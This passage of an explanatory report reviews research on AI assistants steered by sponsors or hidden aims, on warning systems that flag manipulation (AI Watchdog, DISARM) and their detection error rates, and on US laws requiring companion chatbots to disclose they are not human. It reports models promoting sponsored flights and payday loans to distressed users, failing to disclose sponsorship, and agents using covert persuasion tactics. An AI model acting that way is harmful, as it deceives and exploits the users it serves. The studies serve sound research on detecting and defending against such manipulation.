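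Shoppers can also try to counter the steering themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated travel assistant instructed to favour certain airlines. It could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or a comparable one for $500–700. The researchers added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

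Across ten models with downloadable weights, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it fell from 53.0% to zero. These figures measure what models recommended rather than what people chose, so they are not directly comparable with the book experiment.

The table may not have caused the drop in sponsored recommendations, because the request also told the assistant to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, reduced sponsored recommendations to 2.4% in the ten models and 6.5% in the OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to ignore instructions to favour sponsors reduced the rates to 3.7% and 1.5%, respectively. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without a rule for choosing.

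Price is enough to choose between two similar flights, but not between two novels. The instructions in this test were also milder than those in the book experiment, where the model had to push the sponsored product hard. An operator might instruct its assistant to resist such requests.

The main practical obstacle is that shoppers have to know what to ask for. A shop could add a "compare neutrally" button that sends the request for them, but a shop that profits from steering shoppers has little reason to add one. A comparison may also come too late for someone in urgent need. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were told to promote payday lenders and did so to users in financial distress in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues argue that such users are in no position to shop around, and that safety training is the only available control.

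### How chatbots now separate advertisements from answers

In 2024 Werner and colleagues noted that Microsoft had begun to label advertisements in its chatbot, but they saw no consensus on what to label or how. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended advertisements to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's advertising programme reached 89 countries by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

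ChatGPT selects advertisements with a system separate from the one that writes its replies. A language model interprets the conversation to nominate possible advertisements, EconoTimes reports. The system then auctions the placements, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

The advertisements also look different from the answers. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces a visual format with product pictures and a "Learn more" button, shown while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing advertisements in the processing time between prompts.

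If the answers are independent, this arrangement is closer to the chat placement condition in the book experiment than to the persuasion condition. With chat placement, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book even without a label, compared with 55.5% in the persuasion condition with labels. Keeping the sponsor out of the assistant's argument therefore seems to matter much more than labelling the product. Salvi and colleagues likewise call for separating recommendations from commercial aims, and for independent audits of the assistant's instructions, which matter because users cannot tell from the screen whether a sponsor has influenced an answer.

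Software outside the model can attach a "Sponsored" label every time, whereas relying on the model to disclose sponsorship in its own words would be risky. Maier and colleagues report that GPT-4o brought up a sponsored flight in 79 of 100 conversations in which the user had asked to book a different airline. It clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of those 79, although such ratings varied considerably with the grading model.

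In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", a newer format in which someone who clicks an advertisement in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. This is closer to the labelled persuasion condition, because the person can know about the sponsorship and still be talking to an agent with something to sell. It differs in that the user chooses to start the conversation and may expect a sales pitch. But a label on the advertisement would not reveal which tactics the agent uses in the conversation.

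## Warnings that flag manipulation during a conversation

A "Sponsored" label stays the same whatever the assistant writes, which may be one reason it removed so little of the steering in the book experiment. A warning can instead respond to what the assistant has just written. Two research teams have tested such warnings on people in live conversations, and the agent had less influence both times. However, one experiment was small, and the other relied on information a real warning system would not have.

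### A cartoon dog that barks at suspicious replies

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, their prototype with the barking dog, on 150 people in the United States. Each person planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then used it to research a work presentation about social media. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and gave 28 replies in all. In ten of them, the researchers instructed it to use one of five manipulative patterns:

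- **Sycophancy:** complimenting the person's taste or instincts, then making a suggestion.
- **Brand bias:** describing one option warmly and at length, and the other in a single plain sentence.
- **Anthropomorphism:** claiming a human memory or sensation, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- **Sneaking:** introducing a topic the person never raised as if it followed from their question.
- **Harmful generation:** encouraging something risky, such as putting clients' names in the presentation.

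The person made a decision after each of these replies, and the researchers used these decisions to calculate a compliance rate. In one case, the chatbot praised a real Paris hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than a nearby alternative.

One group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. For the last two groups, the dog barked whenever the classifier detected a pattern. A note then appeared with the name of the suspected pattern and a question about the exchange. One of these groups could dismiss the note, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

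| Protection | Compliance rate | Manipulative messages flagged by participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Dismissable warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The dismissable warning lowered compliance by 18 percentage points, or about a quarter, and was the only protection with a statistically significant effect. The share of people who chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel fell from 50% to 13%. But each group had only 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in compliance is roughly 8 to 28 points, based on the standard deviations that Poonsiriwong and colleagues report.

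The researchers had expected the warning that required a reply to work best, because in earlier studies of single decisions, people relied less on an AI's mistakes when they had to stop and think before accepting its advice. In this experiment, compliance among people who had to reply did not differ significantly from compliance in the unprotected group or in the group with the dismissable warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may use up the attention people need to examine the message, or may lead them to rationalise their choice, but they measured neither. People may also have found the task tedious, since the dog barked at nearly half of the AI's replies. The 9-point gap between the two warnings could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra interruption helps.

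The briefings may have helped, even though their effect was not statistically significant. They lowered compliance by about 12 points, two thirds of the reduction from the dismissable warning, and the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. Advance notice did reduce persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's much larger experiments, but it warned people about a model's possible motives, while the Watchdog briefing taught them to recognise particular patterns.

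The compliance rate is a limited measure of protection. No group used a chatbot without the manipulative patterns, so the experiment can't show how many of the suggestions people would have accepted anyway. The rate also covers only decisions that followed manipulative replies, so it would not show whether the barking made people reject good suggestions as well.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

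Participants could flag any of the ten messages they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they flagged messages or in how much manipulation they reported afterwards. People with the dismissable warning resisted the steering best, but they gave the lowest average rating of how present manipulation had been, 3.12 on a seven-point scale.

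Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. The flagging results may have a simpler explanation. Participants had little reason to flag a message when the dog had already barked at it. The briefed groups, who saw no barking, flagged the most messages, and only they had learned the definitions of all five patterns beforehand. This does not explain the low awareness ratings, though, because people who had just seen a series of warnings could easily have reported a lot of manipulation.

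The gap also appeared within individual patterns. Across all groups, people flagged flattery only 4.0% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77.0% of the time. They flagged claims of human experience most often, at 14.0%, but still complied in 73.3% of cases. Compliance was much lower for brand bias, at 29.3%.

These figures do not show that flattery steers people better than brand bias does. After a compliment, people accepted or declined a single suggestion, which many would have accepted without the compliment. In the brand-bias decisions, they chose between two named options, so someone choosing at random would have complied half the time. The flagging figure is easier to interpret, and it suggests that people seldom find flattery suspicious.

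Participants who scored better on a test of telling real news from fake flagged more manipulative messages, but they complied about as often as everyone else. Those who trusted AI more complied more and reported less manipulation. These correlations were weak, and the researchers measured trust after the conversation, so the conversation may have affected it. Still, the correlations suggest that the people who most need a warning may not know to ask for one.

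### A notice that names the tactic and the hidden aim

AI Watchdog showed people the suspected pattern but not the chatbot's possible aim. A second interface, DISARM, shows both. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested it on 488 people in the United States who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent had a hidden, harmful aim related to the topic each person chose, such as overwork or whether companies can be trusted with people's data.

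The researchers adapted the agent from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), which measured how hidden aims shift people's beliefs in everyday advice conversations. The agent could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. It used at most one per reply and backed off when the person resisted.

The DISARM interface stays hidden until the agent's third reply. A notice then appears in the middle of the screen, stating that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the type of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Tags under earlier replies that used a tactic show the user that the manipulation had already begun. After a short tutorial, the interface stops interrupting.

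New manipulative replies still get a small tag. When the user clicks a tagged reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may be influencing the user and describes the hidden aim it may serve. The user can also open a summary of the whole conversation, which shows the share of replies that used a tactic and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

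This layered design came from interviews with 12 people who tried an earlier version. That version had a permanent side panel listing every tactic and aim detected so far, which the interviewees found overwhelming and rarely used. They preferred short tags with details available on request, and most did not want repeated interruptions.

In the main experiment, participants rated a statement related to the agent's aim before and after the conversation. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.30 points towards the aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.30 points with it, a reduction of 12 points, or 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, adjusted for topic, is about 8 to 16 points, and the effect did not vary significantly between topics.

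People's confidence in their ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the warning apparently did not leave them unsure what to think.

The experiment tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so Smith and colleagues cannot tell which of them reduced the belief shift. The opening notice resembles the one in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, which worked without any information about individual replies. If most of DISARM's benefit also came from its opening notice, a much simpler interface might do nearly as well. As with notices shown before a conversation, some people may have been unwilling to admit that the agent had influenced them.

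### What people did with the warnings

Smith and colleagues found that DISARM changed people's opinion of the agent more than their plans to follow its advice. Compared with people without DISARM, those with it rated the agent 0.85 standard deviations lower on ethics (Cohen's *d*) and 0.84 lower on trust in its good intentions. Their intention to act on at least some of the advice was 0.52 standard deviations lower, at 3.23 rather than 4.24 on a seven-point scale. The effect on belief shift was similar, at 0.50.

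*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where disclosure changes how people judge AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share. In the Watchdog experiment, by contrast, a warning changed people's choices without raising their reported awareness. A person's low opinion of an agent or failure to notice manipulation therefore doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

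The timing of the disclosure seems to matter. After the first set of ratings, Smith and colleagues told all participants about the agent's hidden aim. In the group without DISARM, intention to act on the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 that the DISARM group had reported before the disclosure. People who learn about the manipulation only afterwards may already have accepted some of the agent's reasoning.

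The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages that people in the DISARM group sent. A message could fall into more than one category.

| What the user did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Continued without any resistance | 40.5% |
| Disputed the content of the advice | 28.4% |
| Redirected the agent, for example by asking for alternatives | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
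| Challenged the agent's motives | 4.6% |

People disputed what the agent said roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives, even though the interface described those motives. They may have found it more useful to ask for evidence than to accuse a chatbot. Smith and colleagues did not classify the other group's messages, so it is unclear whether DISARM made people push back more.

People who resisted less moved further towards the agent's aim, with a correlation of 0.28. But they may have been easier to persuade from the start, so this does not show that pushing back protects people. Smith and colleagues suggest that an interface could help users ask for evidence or another point of view, much as a "compare neutrally" button could help shoppers. They also argue that resistance should not be left to users alone, and that an agent should drop its hidden aim when someone objects,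 which would be a model-level control.

### How the systems identified manipulation

In DISARM, the agent wrote a plan before each reply that named its tactic and hidden aim. The interface based its warnings on that plan, so it did not have to detect manipulation. This let Smith and colleagues test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. Using the plans is also the study's main limit, because an operator that wants to manipulate people will not share them, and an independent warning system would have to work from the conversation alone.

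Smith and colleagues tried flagging manipulation during conversations and found it unreliable. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and measured their agreement using kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their kappa was only 0.352 to 0.486. A classifier based on a language model agreed with them barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.010 to 0.106. A better model might improve on this, but it would be hard to train or test one while people disagree so much about the correct labels.

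AI Watchdog's classifier did have to work from the text, and it performed much better. It agreed with the script on 92% of replies when Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose it from nine candidates, and on about 80% in the experiment itself. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 150 replies as manipulative or not without seeing the script, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.78.

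Watchdog's patterns were easier to recognise partly because the researchers defined them by visible features and told the chatbot to produce those features. For brand bias, the chatbot had to write two or three warm sentences about one hotel and exactly one plain sentence about the other, and the classifier looked for that kind of imbalance. DISARM's agent had more tactics and more freedom in using them. Smith and colleagues also made it subtler, because interviewees often saw through the first version without help.

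Other research supports this explanation. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) compared automated detectors of propaganda techniques with human readers. Agreement was good for emotionally loaded language (kappa 0.70 to 0.75) but much lower for attempts to create doubt (0.03 to 0.37). People also struggle to agree with each other about manipulation in general. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five annotators who read the same dialogues reached a kappa of 0.429 and found denial and feigned innocence especially hard to judge.

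*CogManip* (2026) is more optimistic about AI judges. It compared an AI's manipulation scores for 1,680 dialogues with human scores and found a correlation of 0.459, which it treats as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation is clearly not due to chance, but the AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores (0.459² = 0.21). That may be enough to compare models over many conversations, but it is weak support for interrupting someone over a single reply.

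Even an accurate detector might not flag the replies that change people's minds. Shen and colleagues applied four existing detection methods to 1,035 conversations and compared the results with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.137). Asking language models to predict the belief change directly worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their predictions were typically off by about 20 points on a 100-point scale.

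*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) also found that manipulative language does not reliably indicate influence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, given a covert goal in conversations about public policy, used manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt in 8.8% of its replies. When it was also told to manipulate, it used them in 30.3% but was not significantly more persuasive. In finance and health, telling it to manipulate did increase its influence on some measures.

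A warning triggered by manipulative language could miss a reply that steers the user with calm but selective arguments. Users may still want to know about manipulation that fails, since they can learn something about the agent from it.

### How many alarms would be correct

In the Watchdog experiment, each person saw 10 scripted manipulative replies and 18 other replies. On average, the classifier missed 1.3 of the manipulative replies, so it caught about 87%. It also raised 4.4 false alarms on the other replies, a rate of about 25%. Because more than a third of the replies were manipulative by design, about two thirds of the alarms were correct.

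Manipulation would probably be rarer in everyday use. If 10% of an agent's replies were manipulative, the classifier would catch 87 of the 100 manipulative replies in every 1,000 and raise false alarms on 225 of the other 900. That 10% is close to the 8.8% that Akbulut and colleagues measured for a model with a covert goal. Only 87 of the classifier's 312 alarms, or about 28%, would be correct. Even if the false-alarm rate fell from 25% to 10%, about half of the alarms would still be wrong.

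These error rates measure how often the warnings disagreed with the script, and the chatbot could have been manipulative when it was not supposed to be. This probably made little difference, because the researchers who checked the sample found manipulation in only 2% of the replies that were meant to be neutral. If an agent never manipulated anyone, about one reply in four would still trigger an alarm, and every alarm would be false.

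Making the detector more cautious about raising warnings would also make it miss more manipulation. In the selection test, one of nine candidates raised false alarms on only 3 of 60 neutral replies, but it missed 15 of the 30 manipulative ones. Newer models may make fewer errors of both kinds. In *MentalManip* (2024), the much older GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, or 35%, and two small Llama models flagged nearly all of them.

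False alarms can also do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with wearable fact-checkers in which faulty alerts steered people away from accurate information. A monitor that wrongly flags good medical or financial advice could likewise lead people to reject it.

### Habituation and general distrust

People tend to stop paying attention to warnings they see often. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, which took 30 to 40 minutes, participants given the dismissable warning saw about 13 alerts. The researchers cite studies of computer security warnings in which people became used to repeated messages, but more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance. People also disregarded warnings more when interrupted in the middle of a task than at a quieter moment.

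Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. Clinicians override 49–96% of alerts about drug interactions and similar risks, according to earlier research cited in *Project Hermes* (2026). Some overrides may be sensible because the alerts are irrelevant. But if most alerts are false, users learn that ignoring them is usually safe and may then miss the important ones.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates a tool's immediate effect from the change caused by earlier exposure to it. At time *t*:

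total effect (τₜ) = immediate effect (δₜ) + habituation effect (Δₜ)

In its example of alert fatigue, an alert still helps as much as before when people heed it, but they heed it less often. If a hypothetical warning reduced compliance by 18 points at first, and people heeded it half as often a month later, it would then reduce compliance by only 9 points. The Watchdog and DISARM experiments each lasted one session, so they mostly measure the immediate effect, before habituation.

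DISARM should reduce the problem because it interrupts the user only once per conversation. But a daily user would still see the opening notice repeatedly, and could learn to ignore both it and the tags.

Warnings might also make people distrust AI in general, including when it is right. The evidence so far is mostly reassuring. Trust in AI did not differ significantly between the five groups in the Watchdog experiment, and Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust after their notice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which teaching people about misinformation tactics improved their judgement without making them distrust everything.

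The DISARM results are less clear. General trust in AI fell both with and without DISARM, but Smith and colleagues measured it again only after everyone had learned of the agent's hidden aim. The fall was significantly larger with DISARM on only one of the four questions, which asked whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Ratings on that question fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale with DISARM and by 0.06 without it. None of these studies tested what happens when a monitor keeps raising false alarms about an honest chatbot.

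### Whether a warning helps people leave

A warning could also make people feel safe enough to continue a conversation they would do better to end, an effect Smith and colleagues call a "protective honeypot". Users might also take the absence of a warning as a sign that a reply is safe, but AI Watchdog's classifier missed about one in eight manipulative replies.

The experiments could not show whether warnings make people more or less likely to leave a conversation, because DISARM's participants had to send at least seven messages and everyone in the Watchdog experiment worked through the same two tasks. Smith and colleagues recommend that future studies let people leave at any time and record when and why they do. In more serious cases, they also want warnings to offer a way out, such as starting a new conversation, switching to another agent or consulting a source other than AI.

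They also suggest using signs of manipulation to stop a reply before it reaches the user. This would avoid relying on the user's attention, as automated filters for companion chatbots also try to do. However, detection errors would be harder to spot because the user would never see the blocked reply.

Neither system has had a long-term field test. Participants in the Watchdog experiment didn't have to pay for the hotel they chose or give the presentation, so they had less reason to check the chatbot's advice than they would in real life. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose running their monitor as a browser extension while people use chatbots for their own purposes. That would show how well it detects unscripted manipulation and whether it changes decisions with real consequences.

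Field tests would also need to cover more than one country. Both experiments took place in the United States, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that praise that seems manipulative in American English may be ordinary politeness elsewhere. The effects of manipulation can also vary by country. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

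## Legally required reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California now require companion chatbots to remind some or all users that they are not talking to a human. These reminders appear on a schedule, so unlike warnings such as AI Watchdog's, they don't depend on a detector that makes mistakes. One-time labels with similar content did little to reduce persuasion, but these laws address a different harm, in which people become emotionally attached to a chatbot and rely on it instead of other people.

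It is unclear whether the reminders prevent this. There appears to be no published trial of them, and two researchers argue that they could hurt isolated users. Most people would also rarely use a chatbot long enough to see a reminder that appears after three hours.

### What New York and California require

New York enacted its law in May 2025 as part of the state budget, and it took effect that November. California's governor signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) in October 2025. The table is based on the statutes as reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

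| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | AI that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | AI with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions |
| Basic notice | All users at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | Known minors, and everyone else if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human |
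| Repeated reminder | All users, at least every three hours | Known minors, at least every three hours |
| Content of the reminder | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human, and the user should take a break |
| Enforcement | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

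Neither law prescribes exact wording. Both also require a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

Both laws exempt customer service bots and various business tools, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT might more easily fall outside New York's. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and a provider might argue that this describes its product even if many people use it for emotional support. California exempts only bots used solely for such purposes. New York's definition also joins its three features with "and", so it might not cover a chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about emotions.

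California's reminder duty is much narrower because it applies only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. Operators may find it harder to avoid knowing this. Under another California law, a developer that receives an age signal from an app store or operating system counts as knowing the user's age range, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). An earlier analysis by the committee shows that a previous version of SB 243 would have required a notice to all users at the start of every interaction and another every three hours.

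California requires a notice for adults only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. The statute doesn't explain how to apply this test, and the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway because users can sue. But users can sue only if the violation injured them, which could be difficult to show because they would have to argue that the notice would have made a difference. New York's attorney general can act on a missing notice without showing injury.

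### How reminder duties spread in 2026

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Legislators in 34 states had proposed around 100 bills that year. Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington were among the states that modelled proposals on SB 243. Most proposals included regular disclosures that a chatbot is not human, but the 16 states' laws may not all require them.

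JCOTS recommends that Virginia go further by requiring a permanently visible statement that the chatbot is not human and a break reminder every two hours for users of all ages. It acknowledges that legislators would be using "untested policy solutions", but considers the harms serious enough to act before the evidence is complete.

The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress that would ban AI companions for minors, originally required chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they were not human, the shortest interval among the proposals. Roll Call (2026) reports that an amendment removed this requirement before the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 in April 2026. According to Roll Call, the amended bill still requires the disclosure at the start of each conversation. It also requires chatbots to state at regular intervals that they do not provide medical, legal, financial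 or psychological services.

The House of Representatives passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, on 29 June 2026. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to remind minors to take a break after three hours. The SAFE BOTs Act, another House bill, sets the same three-hour interval and would block state laws on the matters it covers.

The House and Senate had not agreed on a children's online safety package by 9 October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). They mainly disagreed about whether social media platforms should be legally required to prevent certain harms to minors, rather than about how often a chatbot should identify itself. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

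### Why a reminder might reduce attachment

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who supports the reminders, told Gothamist in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are using an AI but start to treat it like a human and react to it emotionally. He argued that a reminder interrupts this process before it leads to attachment.

For a reminder to work, the user has to notice it, see the chatbot as less human-like as a result, become less attached to the chatbot, and end up better off. But someone could read the reminder and remain just as fond of the chatbot, or become less attached and feel lonelier.

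An interruption might also help regardless of what the reminder says. The New York governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, gives the purpose as to "interrupt extended use". California's reminder tells minors both that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, so if it worked, it would be hard to tell which part was responsible. There is separate evidence on break prompts that don't remind users what a chatbot is.

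### The objection that reminders could do harm

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, made the main case against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that reminders may be ineffective and may worsen distress in people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The paper draws on earlier studies and does not report a trial comparing people who received reminders with people who did not.

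Their argument starts from the fact that people who seek out a companion chatbot usually know that it isn't human. In interviews by the research organisation Data & Society, reported in Oduro (2026), *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, participants were generally not confused about what they were talking to, but still found comfort and a space free of judgement. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment, too, almost everyone recognised the unlabelled chatbot as an AI.

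Some people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human. A machine won't gossip or think less of them, so a reminder might reassure them and lead them to disclose more. If confiding deepens attachment, that would work against the theory behind the laws. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* studied people who use the companion app Character.AI. In the conversations they donated, participants discussed trauma, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. One participant described chatbots as an outlet free of "judgment or trust issues".

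The same message could be painful for someone with few other people to talk to, because it reminds them that their confidant is not a person, without offering them a human one. This seems plausible, but nobody knows how often it happens or how long the distress lasts. A user might merely find the notice irritating.

Critics of the current laws disagree about what should replace them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may help in some contexts but want them carefully worded and timed. Oduro thinks notices that a chatbot is not human are not the most effective protection, yet recommends more frequent disclosures, including during emotionally heavy exchanges. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, reminders could do the most harm during those exchanges.

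Part of the disagreement may be about what the disclosures should say. Oduro wants them to explain a system's limitations, its risks to mental health and the signs of dependence, which users may not already know. New York's notice only has to state that users are not communicating with a human.

### What happens when people see a chatbot as human-like

A user can know that Replika, a popular companion chatbot, is software and still think it has feelings. Psychologists call this tendency to see software as humanlike anthropomorphism. The reminders are based on the assumptions that anthropomorphism is harmful and that a notice can reduce it.

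*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested whether regular use of a companion chatbot affects people's social lives. The study randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed questionnaires on the first day and at the end of each week. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships.

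Within the chatbot group, people with a stronger desire to connect with others tended to see Replika as more human-like. Those who saw it as more human-like also reported that it had a greater impact on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that anthropomorphism is the mechanism through which chatbots affect people's social lives.

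This is some support for the idea that how people see a chatbot matters, but "greater impact" here could mean greater harm or greater benefit. Participants rated the chatbot's effect from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from 4. Answers of 2 (harmful) and 6 (helpful) therefore both got a score of 2. If many of the effects were helpful, a reminder that made Replika seem less human-like could remove a benefit.

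The researchers also measured anthropomorphism rather than varying it experimentally. People who see a chatbot as human-like may differ in other ways that explain their answers, or may start to see it that way because it has affected them. To test whether reducing anthropomorphism changes a chatbot's effect on people, researchers would have to reduce it in a randomly chosen group, for example with reminders.

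The trial also involved much less use than the laws are meant to address. The required 10 minutes a day adds up to 3.5 hours over three weeks. A participant who did only the minimum would never have come close to a three-hour session, so the lack of an overall effect is weak evidence about the heaviest users.

### Users who might still benefit

The objection is weakest for people who do not fully understand what they are talking to. Young children may be less sure than adults that a friendly chatbot is not a person. Some adults may be confused too, perhaps because of cognitive impairment or because a chatbot has claimed to be human. Even 1% of a popular app's users could be a lot of people.

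California's SB 243 fits this reply better than New York's law because it directs notices to minors and to people whom a chatbot could mislead. Narrowing the bill meant that it protects fewer people, but it also spared most adults a message they probably do not need. The problem remains for isolated teenagers, who receive the reminder even if they already know that the chatbot is an AI.

Reminders might also help people in delusional spirals, in which a long series of conversations reinforces a false belief. JCOTS cites a *New York Times* investigation that documented over 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use. A notice could prompt someone to step back before the belief takes hold, but it would have to address the delusion. A person who believes that a chatbot is a conscious being trapped in a computer already agrees that it is not human, so New York's notice would not contradict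 that belief.

No published trial appears to have given repeated reminders to some companion chatbot users and not to others. The closest test is probably Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study of a constant AI banner, but it measured persuasion in a single political discussion, not attachment.

The two critics want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works. A trial of the reminders would need to run for weeks and report results for isolated users separately, since an average could hide harm to them.

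### How many people would see a three-hour reminder

The effect of a reminder also depends on whether anyone sees it. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* asked Character.AI users how much time they had spent chatting per day over the past week. They chose one of six bands:

1. Less than 10 minutes
2. 10–30 minutes
3. 31–60 minutes
4. 1–2 hours
5. 2–3 hours
6. More than 3 hours

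The average answer was 2.75, with a standard deviation of 1.52. These two figures limit how many people can have been in the top band, which is 3.25 above the average. By a standard result in statistics, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the share is at most:

1.52² ÷ (1.52² + 3.25²) = 2.31 ÷ 12.87 = 0.18

So no more than about 18% of participants averaged over three hours a day, and the true share was probably much lower, because it could reach 18% only if nearly everyone else were in the second band. A more natural spread across the six bands would be 25%, 26%, 20%, 14%, 8% and 7%, which almost exactly matches the reported average and standard deviation. The next table uses this hypothetical spread to compare the three-hour interval with the shorter ones that legislators and advisers have proposed. The last column gives the highest share possible with the same average and standard deviation.

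| Interval | Average daily use exceeds it (hypothetical spread) | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (original GUARD Act) | 49% | 69% |
| 2 hours (JCOTS recommendation) | 15% | 30% |
| 3 hours (New York and California) | 7% | 18% |

How many of these people would get a reminder depends on how an operator counts the hours. Both statutes require one at least every three hours for "continuing" interactions, but neither defines the word. The law firm ZwillGen reads California's rule as three hours of continuous use, and the New York governor's announcement refers to three hours of "continued" use. Suppose someone chats for two hours, stops for dinner and then chats for two more. The reminder would appear an hour into the second session if the operator adds the sessions together, but not at all if the break restarts the count.

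The statutes also don't specify how long a pause must be to count as a break, or whether switching to another character starts a new interaction. The rule on switching matters on Character.AI, where participants typically felt at ease discussing private matters with about two chatbots. An operator that wanted fewer interruptions could choose the reading that required the fewest reminders, at least until a court or regulator objected.

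Under the hypothetical spread, about 7% of these users would regularly see a three-hour reminder if the clock counted total daily time. The share would fall to 3 or 4% if the clock counted only unbroken sessions and half of those heavy users had sessions that long. More people would see a reminder occasionally, since someone who averages an hour a day might spend a Saturday afternoon on the app. These are rough estimates based on self-reported use of one app, and people who answer surveys about chatbots may use them more than others do.

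In New York, the notice at the start of an interaction probably reaches far more people than the three-hour reminder, because it can appear every day, even to someone who chats for only five minutes. Users who see it that often may also learn to ignore it. In California, most adults may see neither the notice nor the reminder.

The few people who use a chatbot long enough to see a three-hour reminder may be the ones legislators worry about most, but by then they have already spent a long time with it. More frequent reminders would reach people sooner, but they would also interrupt many more users who have no problem and repeat a potentially hurtful message more often to isolated people.

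Operators could use their own records to count the reminders they show and track what users do next. California will not collect this information through the annual reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027, because the statute limits those reports to crisis referrals and protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

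## Time limits and break prompts for chatbot users

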